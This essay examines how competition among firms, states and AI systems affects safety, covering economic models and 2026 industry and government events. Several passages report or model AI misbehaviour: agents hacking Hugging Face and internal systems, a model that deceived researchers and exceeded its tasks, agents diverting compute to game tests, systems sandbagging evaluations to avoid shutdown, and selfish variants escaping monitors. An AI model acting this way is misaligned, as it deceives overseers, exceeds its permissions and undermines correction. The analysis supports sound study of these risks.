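Competition most threatens a protection when a small country sets it alone, mobile companies pay for it and customers can't see it. Safety inspection in a poor country's export factories meets all three conditions, and Davies and Vadlamannati found the race to the bottom to be strongest in the enforcement of already weak standards.

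## Models of competition among AI systems

Firms and states have so far competed in economies that could not run without people. Factories needed workers, governments needed taxpayers and armies needed soldiers, so even a selfish employer or ruler had some reason to keep people healthy and fairly content. That reason would weaken if AI systems and robots could do the same work more cheaply.

### Institutions that no longer need people

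*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people deliberately influence them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on human work. In the United States, wages make up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so firms mostly pay people to make things for people. If AI did the work, less money might reach households, and firms might have less reason to make what households want.

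Competition can push people out of jobs and decisions even if every AI system obeys its instructions. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that lets software decide in seconds. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety laws when they hire people, but not when they use AI. Students and companies stop investing in skills that they expect AI to make worthless, which makes workers easier to replace. A government that wants to slow the change also has to resist lobbying by the companies that profit from it.

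People might still get richer for a long time. Suppose an economy produces 100, all of which goes to people. AI then raises output to 2,000, and people receive a tenth of it through shares, pensions and benefits. They now have 200, twice as much as before, although they control much less of the economy. But data centres and robot factories need land and energy too. If their demand triples the price of necessities, a household that spends everything on necessities can buy a third less than before, even if its income has doubled.

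Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine called a similar danger the "intelligence curse" in a series of essays in 2025. They compare governments that would depend on income from AI with rentier states that depend on income from oil. Oil seems to have done more to keep existing dictatorships in power than to create new ones. But even oil-rich rulers need soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. A ruler with automated forces would have less to fear from his own people.

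Pensioners are perhaps the best evidence that people whose work is no longer needed can still keep an income. Most of them have stopped working, yet they have kept their pensions, largely because they vote. Voters could likewise secure an income by taxing AI profits, and households that own shares would receive some of those profits directly. The comparison is imperfect because pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and no country has yet had an electorate whose work nobody needed.

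Being needed has also protected people less than the argument implies. The Soviet state needed Ukrainian peasants to grow its grain, but millions of them starved. Mobutu's regime in Zaire needed copper miners and farmers but let mining and agriculture collapse. Historically, people's power to remove their rulers has protected them more than their usefulness has. It is much less clear whether they could keep that power once they were no longer useful.

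### Machines that build machines

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether market prices could restrain software that promotes its own spread. Each firm in their model runs one machine, which is used up in production. The firm decides how much electricity to supply to the machine, and the machine's software divides the output between new machines and goods for people. Every new machine carries a copy of the software that made it.

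A machine of type h makes h new machines before it makes anything for people. Suppose each machine can make 3 units in total. The efficient type, h = 1, replaces itself and makes 2 units of consumer goods. If a copying error creates a type with h = 2, which makes only 1 unit of consumer goods, its descendants double in number every generation unless somebody stops them.

If buyers understand the software perfectly, prices can stop machines that make too many copies of themselves from taking over. Such a machine sells for nothing, so its owner gains nothing from extra copies and cuts off its electricity. Ely and Szentes prove that the efficient outcome can be stable in this case. If buyers can't tell the types apart at all, the machines that copy themselves faster take over, and in the only stable outcome machines produce only more machines.

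Their main result is that slightly imperfect knowledge leads to the same disaster. Buyers see how many machines a firm has made, with a random error of at most a, so an efficient machine never gives a reading above 1 + a. Suppose the market treats mutants as harshly as possible and destroys all the offspring of any machine with a higher reading. A mutant still spreads if

hG(1 + a − h) > 1.

Here h is the number of copies it makes, and G(1 + a − h) is the probability that the error is low enough for the mutant to pass as efficient.

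For example, suppose errors are at most 0.1 in either direction, and their likelihood falls linearly from a peak at zero to nothing at 0.1. A mutant that makes 1.01 copies fails inspection 0.5% of the time and leaves about 1.005 surviving copies on average. If one machine in a million is such a mutant, mutants take about 2,800 generations to equal the efficient machines in number. With instruments ten times as precise, the most successful mutant has only about a hundredth of that advantage and needs roughly 280,000 generations. Better monitoring can therefore greatly delay the final outcome, but under the theorem it cannot prevent it.

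The theorem also requires errors to become vanishingly rare as they approach their maximum size. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, a mutant making 1.01 copies would fail 5% of the time, so its numbers would shrink by about 4% each generation. Destroying every suspicious machine would then protect the efficient outcome.

The model's decisive assumption is that people can switch machines off but cannot rewrite them. But today developers retrain their systems and choose what goes into the next ones. The model would be more realistic if AI systems designed their successors and nobody checked the result thoroughly. It also leaves out inspectors who could search for dangerous software and laws that could ban it, so the market price is the only safeguard.

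### AI systems that police one another

Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, removes human control altogether and asks whether AI agents could keep one another considerate. Half of the agents grow barley and half grow hops, and each needs a partner of the other kind to make beer. After trading, each agent sends part of its beer to people and uses the rest to expand. Its fitness is

f(x, μ) = Σ μ(x′)(1 − s(x))τ(x, x′),

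where x is the agent's type, μ(x′) is the share of type x′ among possible partners, and s(x) is the fraction of beer it gives away. The term τ is 1 if both agents agree to trade and 0 if either refuses.

An agent that gives away half its beer and trades with anyone grows half as fast as a selfish one, so simple altruists disappear. Refusing to trade with selfish agents helps altruists only for a while, because those that stop checking their partners do just as well as those that check. Once agents that don't check are common, selfish agents can find partners again. Refusing to trade with agents that don't check has the same weakness, since some agents will drop that rule too. Chassang avoids this regress with a self-referential rule, under which agents trade only with others that follow it.

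Strict enforcers of this kind can resist a small invasion, because a rare selfish agent finds hardly anyone to trade with. But if enforcers give away half their beer, selfish agents grow faster as soon as they make up more than a third of the population. Enforcers have to exceed two-thirds to win it back. When mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, the population consists entirely of enforcers for only

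(1 − s)^(N−1) ÷ [1 + (1 − s)^(N−1)]

of the time. With ten agents that is about 0.2%, and larger populations do worse.

Chassang's remedy is a pragmatic enforcer, an agent that gives beer away and refuses outsiders only when its own type has a large majority, which is at least two-thirds in the example. Below that level it behaves selfishly, so it never grows more slowly than its rivals. A population with only pragmatic enforcers and selfish agents consists entirely of enforcers at least half the time. But people receive nothing whenever the enforcers are below the required majority.

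Chassang also had a language model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, make the decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds of the game. Each farm had a short list of written principles that its partners could read and that the model revised after every round. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Starting principles | Share of beer sent to people | Beer sent to people | Total beer made | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
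| Give people half | 14% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Also refuse partners who don't share | 22% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Also refuse partners who don't enforce | 27% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Enforce fully only when sharing is common | 33% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Strict enforcement gave people hardly any more beer than the simpler rule, because so many trades were refused and produced nothing. Pragmatic enforcement did best throughout, though sharing declined under it too. In the other three populations, sharing averaged about 6% by the last twenty rounds.

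Some of that decline probably came from the revisions rather than from selection. In each round, there was a 25% chance that the model would rewrite one of a farm's ten possible principles from scratch, so a promise to share had a 2.5% chance of being lost. Even without selection, only about 8% of those promises would survive 100 rounds. All four populations went through the same process, so the differences between them are better evidence about enforcement than the decline is.

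The result depends most on agents being able to see one another's principles and trust that those principles are real. An agent that published a generous constitution but secretly kept its beer would pass the check. Chassang acknowledges that verifying such principles may be difficult without access to companies' secrets. The method also needs many producers that depend on one another, because a single integrated producer has no partners who could refuse to trade with it.

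### Prices as a restraint on AI agents

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, leaves out selection and studies AI agents whose aims stay fixed. A firm gives its agent some computing capacity. The agent cares about the firm's profit, but also about a score that is worthless to the owner, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. It chooses how much capacity, b, to divert to the score in order to maximise

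m(X)Π(A − b) + f(b).

A is total capacity, Π is profit and f is the value of the score. X is the total diversion by all firms, which raises the risk of a common loss that destroys part of everyone's output. m(X) is the fraction of profit that owners can expect to keep given that risk.

Once wages have adjusted, an agent that diverts anything does so until

m(X)γY/a = ψ/(b₀ + b).

The left side is the expected business value of one more unit of useful capacity, where Y is output, a is the capacity still in use, and γ measures how strongly output depends on AI. The right side is what the same unit would add to the score, where ψ is the agent's weight on the score and b₀ is a constant.

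Falling wages limit how much computing power AI agents divert from useful work. If software companies' agents spend so much of it on passing tests that little is left for programming, the companies need fewer engineers, and wages fall. Cheaper engineers make each remaining unit of useful computing more profitable, so an agent whose objective includes profit diverts less than it otherwise would. This restraint works at workers' expense, and it would disappear if AI replaced them, although firms would still find useful computing more valuable as it became scarce.

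The common risk weakens this restraint. Agents who expect others to divert a lot also expect the firm to lose much of its profit, which makes the score more attractive. In one of Pinter's examples, the economy can settle with agents diverting about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity, given the same technology and aims. At 3%, the chance of the common loss is about 14%, and people can expect to consume 86% of what they would with no diversion. At 87%, the loss is almost certain, and expected consumption falls to less than 2% of the no-diversion level.

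This second effect depends on the assumption that a disaster reduces profits more than it reduces the agent's score. If both fell by the same proportion, expecting a disaster would no longer favour diversion, though diversion would still harm other firms. Designers might therefore reduce the danger by making an agent's rewards depend on later consequences. Spending more on verification helps less reliably. When all firms check their agents, useful output and wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and offsets part of the gain. Pinter finds that moving a little money from AI capacity to verification in every firm at once can still make people better off.

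Pinter also prompted leading AI models for plausible values, and their central estimates implied a single outcome with little diversion. This is weak evidence about real agents, but it suggests that the three-way example is a possibility rather than a forecast.

### What rival AI systems would pay people

AI companies compete for customers and workers today, and one might hope that AI systems with aims of their own would compete for people's help in the same way. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, calculates how far this could go. An AI system in his model can produce a fraction θ of its full output without people. If it doesn't care about people, it will give them at most the fraction 1 − θ that they add. Rival systems bidding for the same partners push the human share up to that limit but not beyond it. Both sides can be better off than without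 each other only if

θ < 1 − x.

Here x is the share of resources people need to be as well off as before AI, or to stay productive, whichever is larger. If AI let people produce ten times as much from the same resources, they might need only 10% of them. Trade with AI systems could then benefit people until the systems could produce 90% of their output without human help. At 95%, no system would offer people more than 5%, however many systems were bidding.

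The economics writer Noah Smith argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, because computing power is limited and AI would concentrate on what it does best. Mohseni replies that this requires people's work to be worth more than they need to live on, which comparative advantage alone doesn't guarantee, and that people must also avoid undercutting one another. If several groups can supply the same work, each ends up with the least it will accept. A group that controls something AI can't get elsewhere, such as advanced chips, can escape this, but it may keep the gains for itself.

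Mohseni then lets AI variants multiply according to the resources they keep. Suppose a considerate variant leaves people 10% of the resources and a selfish one leaves them nothing. If monitors catch 20% of selfish variants and take away 60% of their resources, the expected penalty is 12%. That is more than the 10% they gain by leaving people nothing, so selfish variants die out. But if the monitors come from the same AI population, the penalty weakens as selfish variants spread, and they take over once they exceed about one in six of the population. Mohseni therefore recommends monitors from outside that population.

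Mohseni assumes, without proving, that AI will keep growing more independent and that people will lose the power to seriously penalize it. If courts could still punish an AI system, the bargain would change. Mohseni answers that once people lose that power, the enforcers must be AI systems or constraints built into them, so people still depend on someone's concern for them.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, describe how selection could favour helpful AI, at least for a time. Systems built on the same model may fail together, and people may restart the helpful ones first. Suppose helpful systems grow 5% in a normal year and selfish ones 10%, but every tenth year a failure leaves 90% of helpful systems running and only 50% of selfish ones. After ten years the helpful systems have grown by 40% and the selfish ones by 18%. If selfish systems learn to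 restart themselves, so that 80% are left running after the failure, they grow by 89% and overtake the helpful ones.

People also have to know which systems helped. Checking takes effort, and people benefit even when somebody else does it, so Lo and Zhao expect too few people to check. They find that good behaviour established by strict human control erodes once the control ends, unless people keep rewarding it.

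### Natural selection or domestication?

The models of self-copying machines are relevant only if AI systems evolve by something like natural selection. Dan Hendrycks argued in "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023) that they will evolve this way. In his account, AI systems differ, new ones inherit features from old ones, and those that companies and armies prefer become more common. Competition encourages owners to give their systems more independence, and he expects selection to eventually favour systems that protect themselves and acquire resources at people's expense.

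Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that AI development is more like breeding dogs. Wolves survived by looking after themselves, but people chose which dogs would breed, and generally preferred obedient ones. AI companies likewise keep the systems that customers find helpful. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems reproducing without supervision could become very dangerous, but don't expect an ordinary market to produce such systems. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with them, but warns that systems selected to please may become sycophantic.

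In a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" conditions, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" conditions, where AI systems compete freely. They fear that development is moving towards ecosystem conditions. Breeding cows for milk did not make them harder to control, but companies breed AI for intelligence, which may make it harder to control. Anybody can also copy a model whose weights (the numbers that define it) are public and select for whatever traits they like.

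Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. Dog breeders with different tastes produced many breeds rather than one dominant breed. If some AI systems did escape, he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI helping the defenders.

The chess comparison is weak, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board, while AI agents can run code and use the internet. Lo and Zhao describe a test at OpenAI in 2026 in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chassang notes that the agents spread methods and goals through a shared message board but did not, according to the reports, make full copies of themselves. This falls short of natural selection among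 independent organisms, but the agents were also less obedient than one would expect of well-trained systems.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) adds that breeders can judge a complex system only by how it behaves in tests, which may miss rare disasters. If a system fails once in a million tasks, 10,000 tests have a 99% chance of missing the failure, yet it would occur about a thousand times a day if the system handled a billion tasks daily. The paper also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and calls for precautionary regulation.

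In his rejoinder, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that excessive precaution also does harm, as when fear of nuclear power left countries burning coal. He adds that dog breeders also judged by appearance and behaviour for thousands of years. He thinks current systems only seem deceptive, because their spread does not depend on deceiving anyone. This goes too far, because training strengthens whatever answers earn approval, and in El and Zou's experiment that usually increased false or misleading statements.

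The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and Müller and his colleagues accept that people still control most AI reproduction. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls for a measurable test of when a system has moved from breeding towards open evolution, which would help regulators more than further analogies.

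Much of the selection argument would hold even if AI were perfectly domesticated, because an obedient system serves whoever controls it. New York's garages gave drivers what they wanted while everyone else breathed the exhaust. A company could use docile AI to replace its workers and lobby against taxes on the profits, as *Gradual Disempowerment* warns. Domestication also does not guarantee the survival of the domesticated. Mohseni compares people to America's horses and mules, most of which disappeared once tractors and cars could do their work.

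### Could AI make central planning competitive?

If AI systems ran most production, a government might try to put them all under one plan. Computers could at least help with the arithmetic that overwhelmed Gosplan. Oskar Lange claimed in "The Computer and the Market" (1967) that a computer could solve the equations of a socialist economy in less than a second, which was far too optimistic. In 2012 the statistician Cosma Shalizi imagined a computer that needs one second for a planning problem with about 12 million variables. The computing time grows roughly as the number of variables to the power of 3.5, so a detailed plan with a thousand times as many variables would take about a thousand years. Faster machines and approximate methods reduce that time considerably, and a plan doesn't have to be perfect to be better than the ones Gosplan produced.

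Hayek's objection, that useful knowledge is scattered among people on the spot, is harder to overcome. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue in "AI's Use of Knowledge in Society" (2025) that AI can record and process much of this knowledge, and that this favours larger and more centralised organisations. A planner can learn from sensors which machines are idle, but not what customers would have bought at another price or whether an untried method would work. Companies learn these things largely from markets, so a planner who abolished markets would lose that information.

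Replacing factory directors with software might not end the bargaining over targets. Soviet directors hid spare capacity to keep their targets low, and Mohseni finds a similar incentive in AI systems. If people would shut down a system they knew to be highly capable, a capable system that values staying in use does better by performing poorly in tests, whatever its other aims. An AI manager trained to meet output targets might also game them, as Soviet directors did.

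If software in one factory found a better method, planners could install it everywhere the same day instead of waiting for rivals to copy it. But they would still need someone to try the method first and someone to close the factories that could not use it. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, a funder finishes a bad project because the first stage is already paid for. The funder would face the same temptation even with a perfect forecast of the second stage.

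AI would also have to help central planners more than it helps private companies, which can use the same systems. Large companies already plan their own production, and AI may allow them to grow much larger, so an economy run by a few huge firms seems more likely than a return to Soviet-style state planning. Either arrangement would remove the independent traders that Chassang's enforcers rely on and the rival bidders in Mohseni's model. A fully automated command economy might be efficient, but its rulers would have less reason than Soviet leaders did to look after the population.

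## How AI companies and governments have acted under competition

During 2026, AI companies held back several models or slowed their training, and OpenAI said it had lost ground to competitors as a result. These decisions are evidence against the claim that competition stops companies from protecting people whenever doing so puts them at a disadvantage. But a few public cases can't show how often companies put competition ahead of safety. A company usually has to explain why it shelved a finished model, while it has no reason to disclose that it cut a safety test from four weeks to two. Reporters hear about some of these cuts from worried employees, who aren't a representative sample either.

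### Models that companies held back

OpenAI slowed its model development after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The pause covered the newest models intended for release, and the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI also began to monitor all training and testing in which its stronger models use tools. This monitoring increases the computing needed for the work it covers by roughly 20%.

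With a 20% overhead, a company with a fixed amount of computing power can do only 83% (100/120) as much of that work. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so its investors pay. Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down. The handicap is fairly small, since a company that doubles its computing power every year makes up a 20% overhead in about three months.

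OpenAI had its own reasons to pay. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that its agents also compromised parts of its internal research systems in the same incident. The company faced political pressure too, as Senator Bernie Sanders had warned AI companies little more than a week before the announcement that the Senate would act if they did not slow down, TechSpot notes.

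In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had tried to deceive researchers and to act beyond its assigned tasks.

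Customers waited until mid-November for the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had already taken first place in the rankings of the independent tester Artificial Analysis on October 28 (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, October 2026), and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked above GPT-6.2 Astra when Astra was released. Both competitors might have moved up without the delay, and the rankings don't measure how many customers switched.

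This may also not have been much of a sacrifice. An agent that lies about its work and opens apps without permission is a bad product for its buyer, so much of the harm from releasing it would have fallen on OpenAI. A model that serves its buyers well but endangers other people would be a better test.

Claude Mythos Preview comes closer to that, because a model that is good at hacking is valuable to some buyers and dangerous to everybody else. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software. Anthropic gave up general sales of such a model for about two months, until it launched Claude Fable 5, which belongs to the same class but sends some requests to a weaker model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) estimated that Mythos was about seven months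 ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws. A lead of that size gives a company room to be careful, just as a shirt maker with few competitors has the profit margin to pay for a safe factory. Anthropic might have decided differently if a rival had been two weeks behind.

The Chinese company Moonshot had no comparable lead when it removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. The change presumably made the model less useful to people who test their own defences. Rivals don't seem to have gained much, because in early December Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the models whose weights anyone can download (Sebastian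 Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026). The protection may not last, since anyone who downloads Kimi's weights could try to train the missing knowledge back in.

### Faster releases and weaker promises

Other models came out quickly. Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) counts four Google DeepMind releases in the seven weeks up to November 18. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and two smaller models in September, shortly after its pause. Frequent releases make caution commercially riskier, because at Google's pace a company that delays a model by a month faces about two more rival models. They don't prove that companies cut corners, since each release may be a small change and software can run many of the tests.

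Companies have also rewritten their safety commitments and named competitors as the reason. In April 2025, OpenAI announced a new version of its rules for dangerous capabilities (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). The new version allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk does not rise (The Decoder). OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025).

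The condition about overall risk probably gets easier to meet as other companies become less careful, because once one dangerous model is public, a second adds less danger than the first. If every developer adopted such a clause, a single careless release could let all of them loosen their rules. Participants in the vaccine experiment reasoned similarly when they traded because somebody else would do it anyway.

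Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company withdrew this promise in February 2026, citing what would happen if one developer paused while others continued. The worry is reasonable, because a careful company that pauses may only hand the lead to a careless one. But the promise mattered most when competition made it hard to keep.

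### Staff who leave and staff who join

Many employees doubt that their companies will resist competitive pressure. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, agreed and put the risk above 10% within ten years, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also left his company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...*, October 2026).

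Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources and reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Some feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. It also said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. A company that stops selling its best model can still use it to speed up its own research, so competition would continue, but customers and outside testers would see less of it.

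Staff departures can act as selection. If the most worried people leave a company, those who remain are less worried on average, and the company may become less careful even if nobody has changed their mind.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes an opposite force, which he calls a "race to the top", in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When a recruit picks Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. In the earlier notation, this raises b, the benefit a firm gets back from its own scruples. The effect is plausible while a few thousand scarce researchers can choose their employer, though Amodei is not a neutral source. It would weaken if AI systems took over the research.

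Investors have not clearly punished AI companies for warning about danger. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its share prospectus while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. OpenAI postponed its own share sale until it could make safety decisions confidently, but was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. On the same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The victims of those attacks were not customers, so they could not respond by taking their business elsewhere.

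### Companies that ask for rules

Developers increasingly say they can't solve the problem alone. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies called for slower AI development, and an OpenAI researcher, Leo Gao, said survival required coordination (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, thought a temporary pause by one company would not be enough (Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026)).

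*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps: outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree to limit the speed of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which requires giving up some secrecy and staff time but need not slow the company down much. Slower progress, the larger sacrifice, depends on the other two steps.

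OpenAI made a similar proposal on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*, which acknowledges that competition drives progress and gives people choice, but calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit. OpenAI says that it paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and wants shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the plan doesn't set the first limit, or say who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that cheated. Without enforcement, companies could break the rules, just as Ricón's fish farmers could break their contract if there were no court.

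Critics suspect the motives of AI companies that propose slowing down together. Such an agreement may break competition law, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. A limit on speed could still be a good idea, but it would tend to preserve Anthropic's lead, which is a good reason to let somebody else set it.

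Lobbying is better evidence of what companies want than essays are, though it is hard to interpret. The New York legislator Alex Bores accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). In September, Lehane listed independent audits in Massachusetts among the measures OpenAI had supported (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). He also asked Congress for mandatory national rules and endorsed four California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to back. All four had already passed the legislature, so the endorsement came too late to change much.

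### Governments

American officials have cited rivalry as a reason for lighter AI rules. Vice-President J. D. Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. That December, President Trump justified his order against state AI laws on the grounds that American companies needed freedom from cumbersome regulation to win.

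The incidents of 2026 changed this only partly. In May the government signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from innovation without guardrails "in a bid to beat China". An executive order then invited developers to give the government access to their models 30 days before release (JURIST, *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*). Participation is voluntary, and the White House decided to keep its testing framework private (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Customers therefore can't tell which companies meet it, so meeting it does little for a company's reputation.

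On September 29 six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei, who signed, called it only a start. A company that ignores it risks embarrassment and perhaps a tougher law, a possibility mentioned in the accord. Days later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), although the two countries had just agreed on a hotline for reporting incidents.

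Chinese leaders have responded differently in public to the same rivalry, calling for safeguards alongside AI development. In April 2025 Xi Jinping gave a speech calling for both self-reliance in AI chips and software and faster work on AI law and risk warnings. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said at Davos in January 2025 that nobody can accelerate confidently without working brakes. But China has also relaxed rules. Its 2023 regulation of generative AI dropped the fines in the first draft and added language encouraging innovation. A wish to keep up with American companies may well have contributed.

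The European Union postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. The main group of requirements will apply from December 2, 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and those for AI built into regulated products will apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The European Commission, which proposed the delay in November 2025, said that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. It also presented the change as part of a programme to cut paperwork and make European firms more competitive.

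Both reasons were probably real. Standards bodies had missed their deadlines, leaving companies without standards to follow. But the Commission originally wanted the duties to begin soon after the standards were ready, and by the 2027 and 2028 dates at the latest. The final law fixed those dates, so the duties won't begin sooner even if the standards arrive early. The delay gives unprepared firms more time and makes job applicants and borrowers wait longer for protection.

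The same law also banned AI apps that make fake nude images of people, along with AI-generated sexual images of children, from December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, December 2026). Few governments fear falling behind economically without such apps, and a supplier can't escape the ban by moving abroad, because it covers what people in the EU can use. The EU also kept its duties for developers of general-purpose models. OpenAI has published a governance framework that matches its practices to those duties and to Californian law.

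The US Federal Trade Commission has used existing consumer-protection law to investigate AI companies. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026). Penalties for careless conduct would reduce the competitive advantage of neglecting safety. But an inquiry that relies on incidents the companies have disclosed could increase that advantage, because the firm that reports its failures most openly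 is the easiest to investigate.
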